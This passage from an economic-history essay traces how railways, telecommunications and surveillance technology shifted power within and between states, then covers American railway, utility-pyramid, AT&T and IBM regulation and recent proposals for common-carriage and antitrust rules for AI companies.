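Railways also strengthened central governments. A Swedish law of 1842 required every parish to have a school, preferably a permanent one with a skilled teacher. Many parishes chose cheaper travelling schools instead, and priests often cared more about the catechism than about history and geography. The government began to appoint national inspectors in 1861, but they had to cover great distances. One spent 262 days away from home in 1862, often travelling by horse-drawn carriage.

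By 1868 some inspectors could travel by train. The share of children in permanent schools was about 17 percentage points higher in church districts where both the district and the inspector's home area had a station. A station in the district made little difference if the inspector's home area had none, so the inspector's visits probably mattered more than the railway's general effect on the economy. Districts on lines that were planned but not yet built had no clear advantage either, which is evidence against other explanations, such as railway districts being richer.

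Inspectors at that time could do little except report bad schools and embarrass the people who ran them, but they could still be frightening. One stationmaster's son remembered that his father used to run to the telephone to warn the schools as soon as the inspector left the station. Parishes and priests lost some power to the national government in this way, and many children probably got a better education.

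Governments gained more obviously from using railways to move soldiers. Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed. Horses could pull supply wagons, but they ate a great deal, and an army of a million men would soon have starved. Napoleon's armies moved quickly in part because they had to keep finding new land to feed them. Trains could bring food, ammunition and more men from far away, and the telegraph let commanders control such a large force. France was the first country to use railways heavily in a war, when it fought in Italy in 1859.

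Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected the army sizes of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and concluded that railways made mass armies possible. The working paper of the same title, by Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), gives these averages for years in which a great power was at war:

| Century | Average size of army | Share of population in the army |
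|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8 percent |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6 percent |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7 percent |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4 percent |

*Source: Onorato and colleagues.*

Many historians and political scientists credit the French Revolution of 1789 with creating the mass army, because it called on the whole nation to fight. Onorato and colleagues compared army sizes before and after three dates and found no clear change after 1789. After 1859, the average army at war was about 2 million larger, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when effective cruise missiles were becoming available, the share under arms fell by about 2 points. A country that could hit distant targets accurately had less need to send large numbers of men.

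Railways were not the only thing that changed after 1859, so the comparison also included the length of each country's railways. Each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, and accounting for track length removed most of the jump in army size after 1859. This is good evidence that railways mattered, but they cannot be the whole explanation. The average share of the population in the army was about the same in the nineteenth century as in the two centuries before it, and most of the later rise came from the two world wars. The evidence for the decline in army size is thinner, because great powers fought few wars after 1970.

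Mass armies also changed who had to fight. Many governments had long conscripted poor men while letting richer men pay for a substitute. An army of several million needed the middle classes as well, so governments had a reason to make service universal. Austria did so in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Italy in 1907. A handful of countries then adopted universal suffrage around the First World War, which supports the argument that rulers share power with people they need.

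The timing varied too much between countries for conscription alone to explain the extension of the vote. Russia reformed conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament for another three decades. In Britain, most men could already vote when conscription began in 1916.

### Popular movements and separatists

Opponents of governments also used the railways. In the late nineteenth century, most Swedes could not vote. Trade unions, left-wing parties, temperance societies and independent churches campaigned to extend the vote, and by 1910 they had 700,000 members in a country of 5.5 million people. The socialist August Palm, for example, made heavy use of the railways on his speaking tours (Melander, 2019, *Trains of thought*).

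Melander (2020), in *Transportation Technology, Individual Mobility and Social Mobilisation*, measured how much railways helped such movements by following 2,277 municipalities from 1881 to 1910. Railway builders may have preferred growing towns, so Melander used a natural experiment based on two early plans for the national network, from 1845 and 1854. Parliament adopted neither plan, but both influenced where the lines went, and municipalities near the planned routes tended to get railways earlier.

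Municipalities closer to a railway were more likely to have a movement, and their movements had more members and more separate organisations. Melander attributes about a tenth of the growth in each of these three measures between 1881 and 1910 to better railway access. That is a large contribution from a transport network that nobody had designed to help movements grow.

The movements grew where more passengers arrived, but the amount of freight made no difference, and letters and telegrams did not explain the result either. So the railways seem to have helped the movements by carrying people and their ideas, rather than by making places richer. Average travel costs fell by close to 40 percent in the quarter of municipalities that had been worst connected, compared with just over 20 percent in the best-connected quarter.

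Danish railways had a similar effect. *Tracks to Modernity* (Görges, Rove and colleagues, 2025) found that parishes with a railway were more likely to set up folk high schools for adults and assembly houses, where people met to debate and organise politically. Parishes with assembly houses were also more likely to have cooperative creameries, which farmers owned together. This last link is only a correlation, but it suggests that railways may have helped small farmers own part of a new industry as well as discuss politics.

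Neither study can show that railways brought democracy sooner, because the rules on who can vote in national elections are the same across a country. But members of the Swedish movements won many seats in parliament and helped secure votes for women in 1919.

In continental Europe between 1816 and 1945, the arrival of the first railway in an ethnic minority's region raised the yearly chance of a new separatist claim, a separatist war or a successful secession by about 1.5 percentage points. This was a large increase, since the average chance over the whole period was 1.1 percent a year. The effect was strongest among large minorities and in poor countries with weak governments, such as the Russian and Ottoman empires.

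These findings and the Swedish evidence on school inspectors can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A railway makes travel faster for almost everyone who uses it, and its political effect depends on which places it connects. Suppose two towns in a minority region are two days apart by road, and each is six days from the capital. A local railway cuts the journey between the towns to three hours but does not reach the capital. Activists from the two towns can now meet every week, while troops from the capital still take six days to arrive. If the government then builds a line from the capital, troops, teachers and tax collectors can all arrive overnight.

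The European figures fit this explanation. Separatism was more common where a minority's region had better internal connections, and less common where journeys to the capital were faster. When Poles revolted against Russian rule in 1863, the tsar sent the troops that defeated them on the new railway from St Petersburg to Warsaw. But governments chose where to build their main lines, sometimes with rebels in mind, so the evidence about the two types of connection is weaker than the evidence about the first railway.

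Timing may also have mattered, because activists could use a new railway line at once, while a government needed years to build schools and raise a generation loyal to it. The increase in separatism after a first railway lasted for decades and then seems to have faded.

### The British vote

Manchester, the centre of the cotton industry, had no MP of its own before 1832, while some almost empty villages had two. Landowners controlled many of the smaller seats. The Reform Act of 1832 gave seats to Manchester, Birmingham and other growing towns, and extended the vote to about one adult man in five in England and Wales. The Second Reform Act, in 1867, roughly doubled the electorate by including many working men in the towns. A third act, in 1884, gave the vote to many farm labourers and miners, after which about 60 percent of British men could vote.

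Manufacturers had grown rich before 1832 and the Act gave them more influence, so in their case political power did follow economic power. But their wealth doesn't explain why the existing voters and politicians agreed to share power. One theory is that they feared a revolution. Melander cites the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck among those who have found evidence for it. In a 2015 paper, *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck studied the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, in which English farm workers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines.

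A general election followed in 1831, with parliamentary reform as the main issue. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each English constituency and compared the counts with the results. Supporters of reform won more seats where more riots had occurred nearby. The voters already belonged to a privileged minority, so many of them seem to have preferred to give up some power after seeing the violence for themselves.

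The Act also needed the approval of the House of Lords, which rejected a reform bill in October 1831. Serious riots broke out in Nottingham and Bristol. The Lords gave way the next year, after the king agreed to appoint enough new members to outvote them. Fear of disorder probably influenced the king and the Lords as well as the voters, but a comparison of constituencies cannot measure its effect on them.

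Threshing machines helped to cause England's Swing riots of 1830, because threshing by hand had given farm workers much of their winter employment. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that unrest was more common in parishes where the machines had spread. Steam played little part, because horses or water drove most of the machines. The riots helped to spread political power, but the rioters themselves did not gain it. The courts sentenced hundreds of them to transportation to Australia, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884 for the vote.

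In 1867 fear of revolt was probably less important. The Reform League, which campaigned for votes for working men, defied a government ban that May by holding a huge meeting in London's Hyde Park. But Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives in the Commons, also wanted to defeat the rival Liberals, and he accepted changes that gave the vote to far more people than his original bill would have. Some politicians thought that better-off workers had become respectable enough to be trusted with the vote.

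Industry had also brought workers together in towns, where they could organise more easily than in scattered villages. This may be the clearest link between steam and the extension of the vote in 1867, though its effect is hard to separate from those of rising wages, cheap newspapers and rivalry between politicians.

Even after workers gained the vote, the share of wealth held by the richest 1 percent kept rising until the First World War. The vote gave workers a real share of political power, but the rich still had other ways to defend what they owned. Until 1911, MPs received no salary, so few workers could afford to sit in Parliament, and the House of Lords could block any bill.

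### Mobile internet and facial recognition

Computing has also helped both governments and their critics. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, a 2021 paper by the economists Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, combined surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with maps of the spread of fast mobile internet between 2008 and 2017. Approval of government fell as coverage spread, but only where governments did not censor the internet. Among those places, it fell further where the press and television were censored, probably because people there had more to learn.

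Some of what people learned through mobile internet was about real corruption. News of the Panama Papers, leaked documents about secret offshore companies, made people more likely to think their government was corrupt, and the effect was stronger in regions with mobile internet. As coverage spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them, but other opposition parties did not. Mobile internet therefore weakened incumbents, but it did not necessarily spread power more widely, because a populist party can also concentrate power once it wins.

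Facial recognition has helped the Chinese state stay in control, and the state's demand for it has helped the country's AI industry. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition systems after protests in their area, and that the new systems reduced later unrest. The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more new software, including products for private customers.

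Anyone who could afford a ticket could take a train to a protest, and anyone with a phone can read about a corrupt minister if the government allows it. A protester gets no such benefit from a network of police cameras. There is therefore much less reason to expect surveillance technology to help both governments and their opponents than there is for transport and communication. However, the Chinese evidence comes from one country that was already authoritarian, and courts or elected politicians elsewhere may restrict how the police use the same systems.

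### Power between states

Steam changed the balance of power between countries as well as within them. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain produced about 4 percent of the world's manufactured goods in 1800 and 20 percent in 1860. British steamships also carried guns up rivers against the current in China during the First Opium War of 1839–42. By 1913 Britain's share of manufacturing had fallen to about 14 percent, and the United States had 32 percent.

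In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's rise to dominance depends most on how quickly and widely it adopts a general-purpose technology. He disagrees with the common explanation that a country becomes dominant by inventing the most important new products and leading the industries that make them. A technology that improves most industries can raise productivity across the whole economy, whereas a new industry can make a country rich for a while.

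A country could gain much more by using a new technology across many industries than by leading a new industry. Suppose one country leads a new industry that makes up 2 percent of its economy, and doubles that industry's output. Its total output rises by 2 percent. Another country invents nothing, but uses a new machine to raise output by 10 percent in industries that make up half of its economy. Its total output rises by 5 percent.

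Ding attributes Britain's early lead to its many mechanics and engineers, who could build, repair and adapt machines in ordinary workshops. For example, a Frenchman, Louis-Nicolas Robert, patented the papermaking machine in 1799, but engineers in England made it a commercial success. Ding similarly argues that in the late nineteenth century, the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools across many industries, even though Germany led in chemicals.

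Computing seems to fit the argument too. Japan led in several electronics industries in the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But in 2000–05 the United States had almost twice as many computers per person as Japan, according to Ding and Dafoe. This figure is only suggestive, because richer and faster-growing countries can buy more computers, so wide adoption may partly be a result of economic success. Japan also suffered a financial crash in the early 1990s, which had little to do with how many computers it used.

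Ding and Dafoe apply the same idea to armed forces. Electricity changed communications, transport, fortifications and the control of guns, so an army needed far more than one good electrical weapon to benefit fully. In 1904 the Russian military was among the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but it had few electrical firms and engineers to draw on. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and its forces fell behind in using electricity.

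Russia did keep pace with Britain in adopting submarines, a much narrower technology. This makes it less likely that Russia's military was bad at adopting new technology in general. But two countries and two technologies are a small sample, and Russia also lost a war and went through a revolution and a civil war during this period.

In a 2025 podcast from the think tank ECIPE, Ding describes the book's question as a narrow one: if technology did drive Britain's rise, how did it do so? Coal, trade, the navy and the empire could also have contributed to that rise, and Ding does not offer adoption as a complete explanation of why countries become powerful.

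The argument implies that a country could produce the best AI models and still fall behind a rival whose businesses and armed forces used AI more widely. Ding and Dafoe also doubt that AI will let weaker military powers quickly overtake the United States, as some analysts expect. They think a military needs skilled people, companies and infrastructure in the civilian economy to make full use of a technology like AI, and these take a long time to build.

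## Control of the networks and the rules that limited it

Ding argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology when many businesses adopt it. But a business that ships by rail or runs on electricity depends on whoever owns the network. In the United States, this left millions of customers dependent on a few railway and power companies. Governments tried to limit this kind of power by regulating prices, breaking up companies and opening patents to rivals.

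### Why networks have few owners

A railway is expensive to build, but carrying one more ton on it costs little. Suppose a line between two towns costs 1 million dollars a year in interest and upkeep, plus 1 dollar for each ton it carries, and the towns ship 500,000 tons a year. With one railway, the cost is 3 dollars a ton. If a second company builds an identical line and takes half the traffic, each company spends 5 dollars a ton. Economists call such an industry a natural monopoly, because one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. *The Changing Structure of the Electric Power Industry*, from the Energy Information Administration, applies the same idea to the early power companies.

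Competition between the two railways is also unstable. Once the tracks exist, any rate above 1 dollar a ton covers the extra cost of carrying another ton, so each company has a reason to undercut the other. Both may end up charging too little to pay their interest. American railways responded to this problem by agreeing on rates and merging, and some went bankrupt.

High fixed costs mattered less where customers had an alternative. Merchants on the Erie Canal or the Mississippi could send goods by boat, which kept railway rates down. A wheat farmer in Iowa with only one line nearby had to pay what the company asked or haul the crop a long way by wagon.

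### Railway rates and the Interstate Commerce Act

Railways charged less where they had rivals and more where they had none. If three lines connected a city to a port 300 miles away, but only one served a small town halfway along its route, that railway might charge the city's merchants 30 cents to ship 100 pounds of flour to the port and the town's merchants 45 cents to ship the same amount half as far. Large customers could also bargain for secret rebates. Standard Oil shipped so much that it could make the railways compete for its business, while small refiners paid the full rate. Railway managers could therefore influence which towns and companies grew.

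In the 1870s Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, which set maximum rates or created commissions to do so. The laws were named after the Grange, a farmers' association, though merchants in towns with high rates wanted them too. Wisconsin soon repealed most of its law, after railway companies blamed it for a halt in new building. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of regulation in 1877, reasoning that a business the public depends on must accept public control. But in 1886 it ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders.

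Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required railways to publish their rates, keep them "reasonable and just" and treat similar customers alike. The Act banned secret rebates and agreements to share out traffic. It also banned charging more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line under similar circumstances. English courts had long applied common carriage, the duty to serve all customers on equal terms, to ferrymen and innkeepers. The Act added a federal commission to enforce this duty on railways.

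The commission was weak at first. The Supreme Court sided with the railways in 15 of the 16 commission cases it heard before 1906, and in 1897 it ruled that the commission had no power to set rates. Congress gave the commission that power in the Hepburn Act of 1906, nineteen years after the original law. The act also barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because some owned coal mines and could overcharge independent mines for transport.

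While Congress and the courts argued over rates, the railways were merging. Fortune (2026) counts three booms and busts in railway building between 1869 and 1896, with spending peaking at 400 million dollars a year, nearly 5 percent of national output. The historian Richard White told Thompson that most of the period's general crashes began with a railway depression. After the panic of 1893, companies with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. The banker J. P. Morgan reorganised many of them and combined several into the Southern Railway. According to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the mileage by the early 1900s.

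Antitrust law may have sped up the mergers. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that agreements on rates broke the Sherman Act of 1890, the main law against monopolies, so companies that wanted to stop undercutting one another had more reason to merge. But in 1904 the Court dissolved a huge holding company that controlled two parallel railways to the Pacific Northwest.

Even these large groups did not capture most of the gains from railways, which fits Donaldson and Hornbeck's finding that landowners gained a great deal. Kshirsagar gives three reasons: railways charged by weight and distance, they could not see which farms were most profitable, and running farms would have required quite different skills. The first reason is slightly oversimplified, because railways charged far more per ton for silk than for coal. But they could not identify an efficient wheat farmer and demand a share of his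 extra profit.

### Whose side the regulators took

Some historians doubt that the commission was ever meant to protect customers. Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that the railways themselves wanted federal regulation, because their own attempts to end rate wars kept failing. A ban on secret rebates helps a small refiner, but it also makes it harder for railways to undercut one another. The Pennsylvania Railroad helped draft the stronger ban that Congress passed in 1903. The economist Paul MacAvoy concluded from grain rates between Chicago and the Atlantic coast that the 1887 Act at first helped the railways keep to the rates they had agreed.

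Average rates give this claim only limited support. The charge for carrying a ton one mile fell from about 0.94 cents in 1890 to 0.73 cents in 1900, and was about 0.75 cents in 1910. Wholesale prices rose by about a quarter between 1900 and 1910, so railway rates fell by about a sixth relative to other prices in the decade when the commission gained real power. They had fallen slightly faster in the 1890s, when the commission was weak, so better engines and busier lines probably did more to lower rates than regulators did.

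The commission's decisions are better evidence against Kolko's claim that it served the railways. In 1910 the commission refused the railways' request for a general rate increase. The historian Albro Martin later argued that such refusals deprived the railways of investment. A commission that served the railways would probably not have drawn this criticism.

The claim is more convincing for the years after 1920. Congress let the commission set minimum as well as maximum rates, and in 1935 gave it control over long-distance road haulage, which it used to limit competition from lorries. After Congress freed most railway rates in 1980, average rates, adjusted for inflation, fell for two decades. But several of the largest railways had gone bankrupt in the 1970s, so by then the commission was protecting an inefficient industry more than a profitable one.

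Average rates don't show whether the law achieved its main aim of equal treatment, because the average can fall while one town still pays far more than another. Retaliation is also hard to see in averages. Baratta (2026), in *Union Pacific Tried to Conceal 'Offhand' Remarks Threatening Shippers*, reports on a video in which the railway's chief executive spoke of charging an extra 3 or 4 percent to shippers who had opposed a merger, "to teach you a lesson". Even a remark like this may discourage a captive customer from speaking to regulators, so control of a network can give a company political power even if it pays no politician.

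### How a pyramid of holding companies works

Electric companies accepted regulation earlier in their history. A city or state gave a company the exclusive right to supply an area, and the company had to serve everyone there. Georgia, New York and Wisconsin set up state commissions to regulate power companies in 1907, and more than 20 other states soon followed. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, had campaigned for state regulation, which would protect companies like his from rivals and from city councils that wanted to take over the supply.

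The commissions usually let a company charge enough to cover its costs and earn a fair return. Holding companies could exploit this. A holding company in New York could buy control of a power company in Ohio and sell it engineering or management services at inflated prices. The Ohio commission would treat the bill as a cost and let the power company charge customers for it, and the commission had little power to inspect the holding company's accounts.

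Holding companies were also useful to small power companies, which lacked engineers and found it expensive to borrow. A large group could supply both the skill and the money. Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues (2013), in *The Great Pyramids of America*, report that people in the 1920s credited the groups with cutting costs and allocating capital well.

Critics were alarmed by how little money an owner needed to control a large group. Suppose a power company has 100 million dollars of shares. A holding company can control it by buying 51 percent for 51 million. If the holding company raises that 51 million by selling its own shares, a second holding company can control it by buying 51 percent of those shares for about 26 million. After two more steps, an investor at the top controls the power company with about 7 million dollars (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 × 100 million).

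Borrowing made the investor's stake even smaller. In the last column of the table, every company raises half its money from bonds, which carry no votes.

| 51 percent stake in | Cost with shares only | Cost with half from bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Power company | 51.0 | 25.5 |
| First holding company | 26.0 | 6.5 |
| Second holding company | 13.3 | 1.7 |
| Top holding company | 6.8 | 0.4 |

*Millions of dollars, for a power company that has raised 100 million. Invented example.*

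The real pyramids were about this steep. *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff report by the American investment regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), records that in 1931 the holders of common stock worth less than 1 percent of total assets controlled five utility systems. A pyramid therefore concentrates power in a way that wealth statistics don't show. In those statistics, the investor in the last column would own 0.4 million dollars, though he controls a company with assets of 100 million.

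The same borrowing made the pyramids fragile. Suppose the power company earns 6 million dollars a year before interest, each company pays 5 percent on its bonds, and each passes all its profit up to its shareholders. If earnings fall by a third, the power company can still pay its interest easily, but the first holding company loses almost 90 percent of its profit and the second cannot pay its interest.

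Estimates of the industry's concentration differ. In *The 'Death Sentence,' Organizations, and Firm Performance*, Pérez-González (2014) quotes a figure for 1931 that the 40 largest groups accounted for 89 percent of American power output. According to the SEC report, 16 systems generated 76.4 percent of the electricity from private plants in 1929–32, and three of them generated 44.5 percent. A popular figure is that eight holding companies controlled 73 percent of the investor-owned industry at about the same time.

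These figures differ partly because they cover different numbers of groups, but they cannot all come from one ranking. If eight groups had 73 percent and 16 had 76.4, the ninth to sixteenth averaged about 0.4 percent each. The next 24 would then have averaged about 0.5 percent, which is impossible in a ranking by size. The sources probably grouped companies differently, since some holding companies owned minority stakes in others. The figures may also mix shares of output with shares of customers or assets. The figure for the top three comes from a seven-year federal investigation and is enough to show that a few groups held most of the control.

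### Insull's collapse and the Act of 1935

Insull, a former secretary to Thomas Edison, moved to Chicago in 1892, when about thirty companies sold electricity there. He bought out rivals, built larger power stations and lowered prices to attract customers. In 1926 he gave about $125,000 to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, the chairman of the Illinois commission that regulated his companies. Smith won, but the Senate refused to seat him.

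At the end of the 1920s Insull feared that Cyrus Eaton, a financier who was buying shares in his companies, would take control of them. He set up two investment companies to hold controlling stakes, and in 1930 he bought Eaton's shares for 56 million dollars, much of it borrowed. New York banks took shares as security and demanded more as prices fell, until Insull had none left to pledge. The collapse wiped out the holdings of 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders, according to Cudahy and Henderson in *From Insull to Enron*. Most had considered electricity a safe investment. Prosecutors charged Insull with fraud, but juries acquitted him.

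His was one of many failures. Between 1929 and 1936, 53 utility holding companies went bankrupt. The federal investigation found that some holding companies had made profits of 50 to more than 300 percent on services they sold to their own power companies. The 151 firms it studied had raised the stated value of their assets by a total of 1.4 billion dollars, which made their profits and dividends look justified.

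Franklin Roosevelt, who had used Insull's collapse in his 1932 campaign, wanted to abolish most of these holding companies. The industry fought the bill hard, and the House of Representatives removed its strictest part. Congress restored a softened version after investigators revealed that holding companies had paid for their lobbying with money that the power companies had collected from their customers.

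U.S. Congress' *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (1935) lists control "through disproportionately small investment" among the abuses it was meant to end. It treated any company with at least 10 percent of a utility's voting shares as a holding company. Holding companies that operated across state lines had to register with the SEC and get its approval before they sold shares or bought other companies. The clause the industry called the "death sentence" generally limited each of them to one connected regional system and required it to simplify its structure.

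The companies challenged the law in court before they complied. The Supreme Court upheld the duty to register in 1938, and the SEC began proceedings against the largest groups in 1940. The Court upheld the death sentence clause in 1946, and the SEC had nearly finished enforcing it by 1952. At the peak, 234 people at the SEC were assigned to the work. According to Pérez-González, the share of electric companies that belonged to a holding company fell from 86 to 40.8 percent between 1935 and 1955. The share with more than two layers of owners above them fell from 64 to 2.3 percent.

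### Taxes, shareholders and the end of the pyramids

In *The Corporate Pyramid Fable*, Bank and Cheffins (2010) find that the 1935 Act ended the utility pyramids and that pyramids were already rare in other industries. They reject a common explanation that credits a different New Deal policy, a tax on dividends that one company received from another. From 1935, this meant the same profit could be taxed at every level of a pyramid, but they find that the tax did not lead companies to dismantle pyramids quickly.

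The early tax was small. In 1937, companies paid the normal 15 percent rate on only 15 percent of the dividends they received from other companies, an effective rate of 2.25 percent. A dividend that passed through three holding companies would have lost less than 7 percent of its value, a weak reason for owners to give up control. The "death sentence" clause forced most of them to do so.

Outside utilities, taxes may have mattered more. Kandel and colleagues traced the owners of large American companies between 1926 and 1950 and found more than 50 business groups, only about a fifth of them mainly in utilities. They agree that the 1935 Act broke up the utility groups. But groups in manufacturing and other industries also shrank, especially in the 1940s, after the dividend tax had risen. A parent company could avoid the tax if it owned more than 85 percent of a subsidiary, and many parents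 increased their stakes. A stake that large defeats the purpose of a pyramid, which is to control companies with little capital. Kandel and colleagues also think stronger shareholder rights contributed, though they call this part of their evidence speculative. They count many more groups than Bank and Cheffins do, so the claim that the Act rather than taxes ended the pyramids is well supported only for utilities.

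Shareholders seem to have expected to lose from the Act. Mahoney looked at share prices around the main events in Congress and found that when the Act became more likely to pass, the top holding companies and the companies beneath them both lost value. He concludes that outside shareholders in the subsidiaries had benefited from having a controlling owner, because the subsidiaries should have gained value if holding companies had mainly been exploiting those shareholders.

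Pérez-González followed 291 power companies from 1937 to 1960 and reached a less favourable view of the holding companies. Comparing independent companies with the rest would mislead if holding companies had kept the best ones. He therefore used each company's distance from its group's main system, because the Act forced groups to sell distant companies whether or not they were doing well. Companies that became independent for this reason grew faster, wasted less energy and earned higher profits than those that stayed in a group. They also charged lower prices where the holding company had fought the Act in court. The comparison is imperfect because distant companies may have differed in other ways, such as serving faster-growing regions.

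Both results could be right. Share prices in 1935 reflected what investors feared, and investors did not know how the SEC would carry out the break-up. They may also have expected regulators to set lower rates once holding companies could no longer hide their costs. Lower rates would hurt shareholders but help customers, so Mahoney's evidence does not show that the country as a whole lost.

In the early 1980s the SEC itself asked Congress to repeal the Act, because other laws by then protected investors and the Act made it harder for new kinds of power company to compete. Congress made exceptions to the Act in 1978 and 1992 and repealed it in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*.

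### Telephones and computers

The American telephone network had one main owner for much longer. American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), also known as the Bell System, owned most local telephone companies, the long-distance lines, an equipment manufacturer and the research centre Bell Labs. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate the manufacturer from the rest. The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep the manufacturer. In return, AT&T had to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents free of charge to almost any American company, and stay out of businesses other than regulated communications.

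The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues measured the decree's effect in a 2020 paper, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. New patents cite the older ones they build on, so the paper compares citations to Bell's patents with citations to similar patents from other companies. After 1956, inventors outside telecommunications built more on Bell's work. The decree had no measurable effect within telecommunications, because AT&T still bought its equipment from its own factory and a rival had almost nobody to sell to.

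Computing had a dominant company too. IBM made most of the world's large computers and included software and technical help in the price, so independent programmers had to compete with software that seemed to be free. The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969, and in June the company announced that it would charge separately for much of its software and services. IBM also had commercial reasons for the change, because software was becoming expensive to write. Independent software companies, some of which already existed, then grew quickly. The government dropped the lawsuit in 1982. By then smaller computers from other companies were weakening IBM's position.

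In 1974 the Justice Department filed a new suit against AT&T that went much further. AT&T agreed to a break-up, and on 1 January 1984 its local networks passed to seven regional companies. AT&T kept its long-distance lines, but the regional companies had to connect its competitors on equal terms. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to a little over half by the mid-1990s. Prices also fell, partly because regulators cut the fees that long-distance companies paid to local ones. The local networks remained monopolies. After Congress relaxed the rules in 1996, most of the regional companies merged, and one of them bought AT&T itself in 2005.

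| Remedy | Began | Took effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway rate regulation | Act of 1887 | 1906, power to set maximum rates | Seven large railway groups |
| End of utility pyramids | Act of 1935 | By 1952 | Regulated local monopolies |
| Free licences for Bell's patents | Lawsuit of 1949 | 1956 | AT&T's telephone monopoly |
| Separate pricing of IBM software | Lawsuit of January 1969 | Announced in June 1969 | IBM's lead in large computers |
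| Break-up of AT&T | Lawsuit of 1974 | 1984 | Seven regional monopolies |

IBM could change its prices in months because it kept its main business. Remedies that threatened a company's control of the network took ten years or more because the owners had strong reasons to fight them in court. Slower remedies did not always last longer. The utility pyramids did not return for half a century, but the telephone companies began to recombine within about a dozen years.

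### Proposals for AI

Several writers want to apply similar rules to AI companies. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *AI Neutrality* (2026) divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, foundation models (large models on which others build products) and applications. A start-up that sells a coding assistant usually pays for access to another company's model, and that company may sell a coding assistant of its own. The same group's *Net Neutrality for AI* describes the model company's control over access as a "kill switch" over competing products. The main example is Windsurf, a coding product that lost access to Anthropic's Claude models after reports that OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, was in talks to buy it.

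The proposed rule is a form of common carriage. Companies that sell access to their models could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers on access, speed, price or quality, according to Vanderbilt Law School's summary, *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue for the same rule in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Ramzanali told the Senate that American telecommunications companies have worked under such rules for nearly two centuries (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026).

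Other proposals would change who owns what. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) wants Congress to separate AI models from data centres, much as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banks from investment banks. He also suggests utility-style regulation and a new agency to enforce it. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* proposes using existing antitrust law to unwind cloud companies' stakes in AI developers. These ideas resemble the Hepburn Act's ban on railways carrying their own coal and the break-up of the utility groups.

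Kshirsagar argues that AI may need such rules more than railways did. A cloud company can see which of its customers' products are heavily used, and it already has the skills to build a competing product. No regulator limits what it charges. Farmers would have had a much harder time with a railway company that could see their accounts and knew how to farm. Kshirsagar thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best check on this power.

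Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a railway-style crash in investment unless regulators act first. He has also said that three companies control two-thirds of American cloud computing capacity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists*.

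The mergers after 1893 support the warning, and the strongest AI companies may be in a stronger position than Morgan was. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the big cloud companies have enough money to absorb short-term losses and are among the firms best placed to gain in the long run. But track bought in the 1890s would last for decades, whereas Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips are useful for only one to three years. A bust would therefore leave less equipment worth buying, and buyers might mainly gain researchers, models and customers. The cloud companies could also be in trouble themselves because, as Ramzanali points out, they have begun to borrow heavily.

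He wants Congress to prepare its response before a crash, because laws written in a hurry tend to be narrow. The history of Insull gives another reason. Cudahy and Henderson argue that during a boom officials give in to political pressure and neither write new rules nor enforce old ones, so regulation arrives after investors have lost their money. If AI companies also fought new laws in court for as long as the utilities did, several generations of chips would be replaced before the laws took effect.

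Critics also have good reasons to doubt these proposals. The case for common carriage is strongest where customers have no alternative, and a start-up that loses one model can often switch to another. Switching takes time and may make its product worse, but it is easier than changing railways was for an Iowa farmer. A developer may also have a fair reason to refuse a customer, such as a risk of misuse, and regulators would have to decide which refusals were unreasonable.

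Equal prices can even weaken competition. MacAvoy's evidence suggests that open, uniform rates helped railways avoid undercutting one another, and a few large AI companies might use public price lists in the same way. Rules can also burden small companies more than large ones. Chakravorti argues in *What if Regulation Makes the AI Monopoly Worse?* that regulators trying to protect the public in 2023 unintentionally made further concentration more likely. Reason (2019) criticised Senator Elizabeth Warren for naming, before any court had heard a case, the technology companies she would break up.

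Blocking mergers avoids many of these problems because regulators do not have to set prices or run an industry, and they already have the legal power to act. But American merger law can allow an otherwise illegal purchase if the company for sale is about to fail and has no other suitable buyer. In a crash, many AI start-ups might meet those conditions. If regulators blocked the sales anyway, some start-ups would close, and their researchers could still take jobs at the dominant companies.

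## Taxes, unions, schools and public provision

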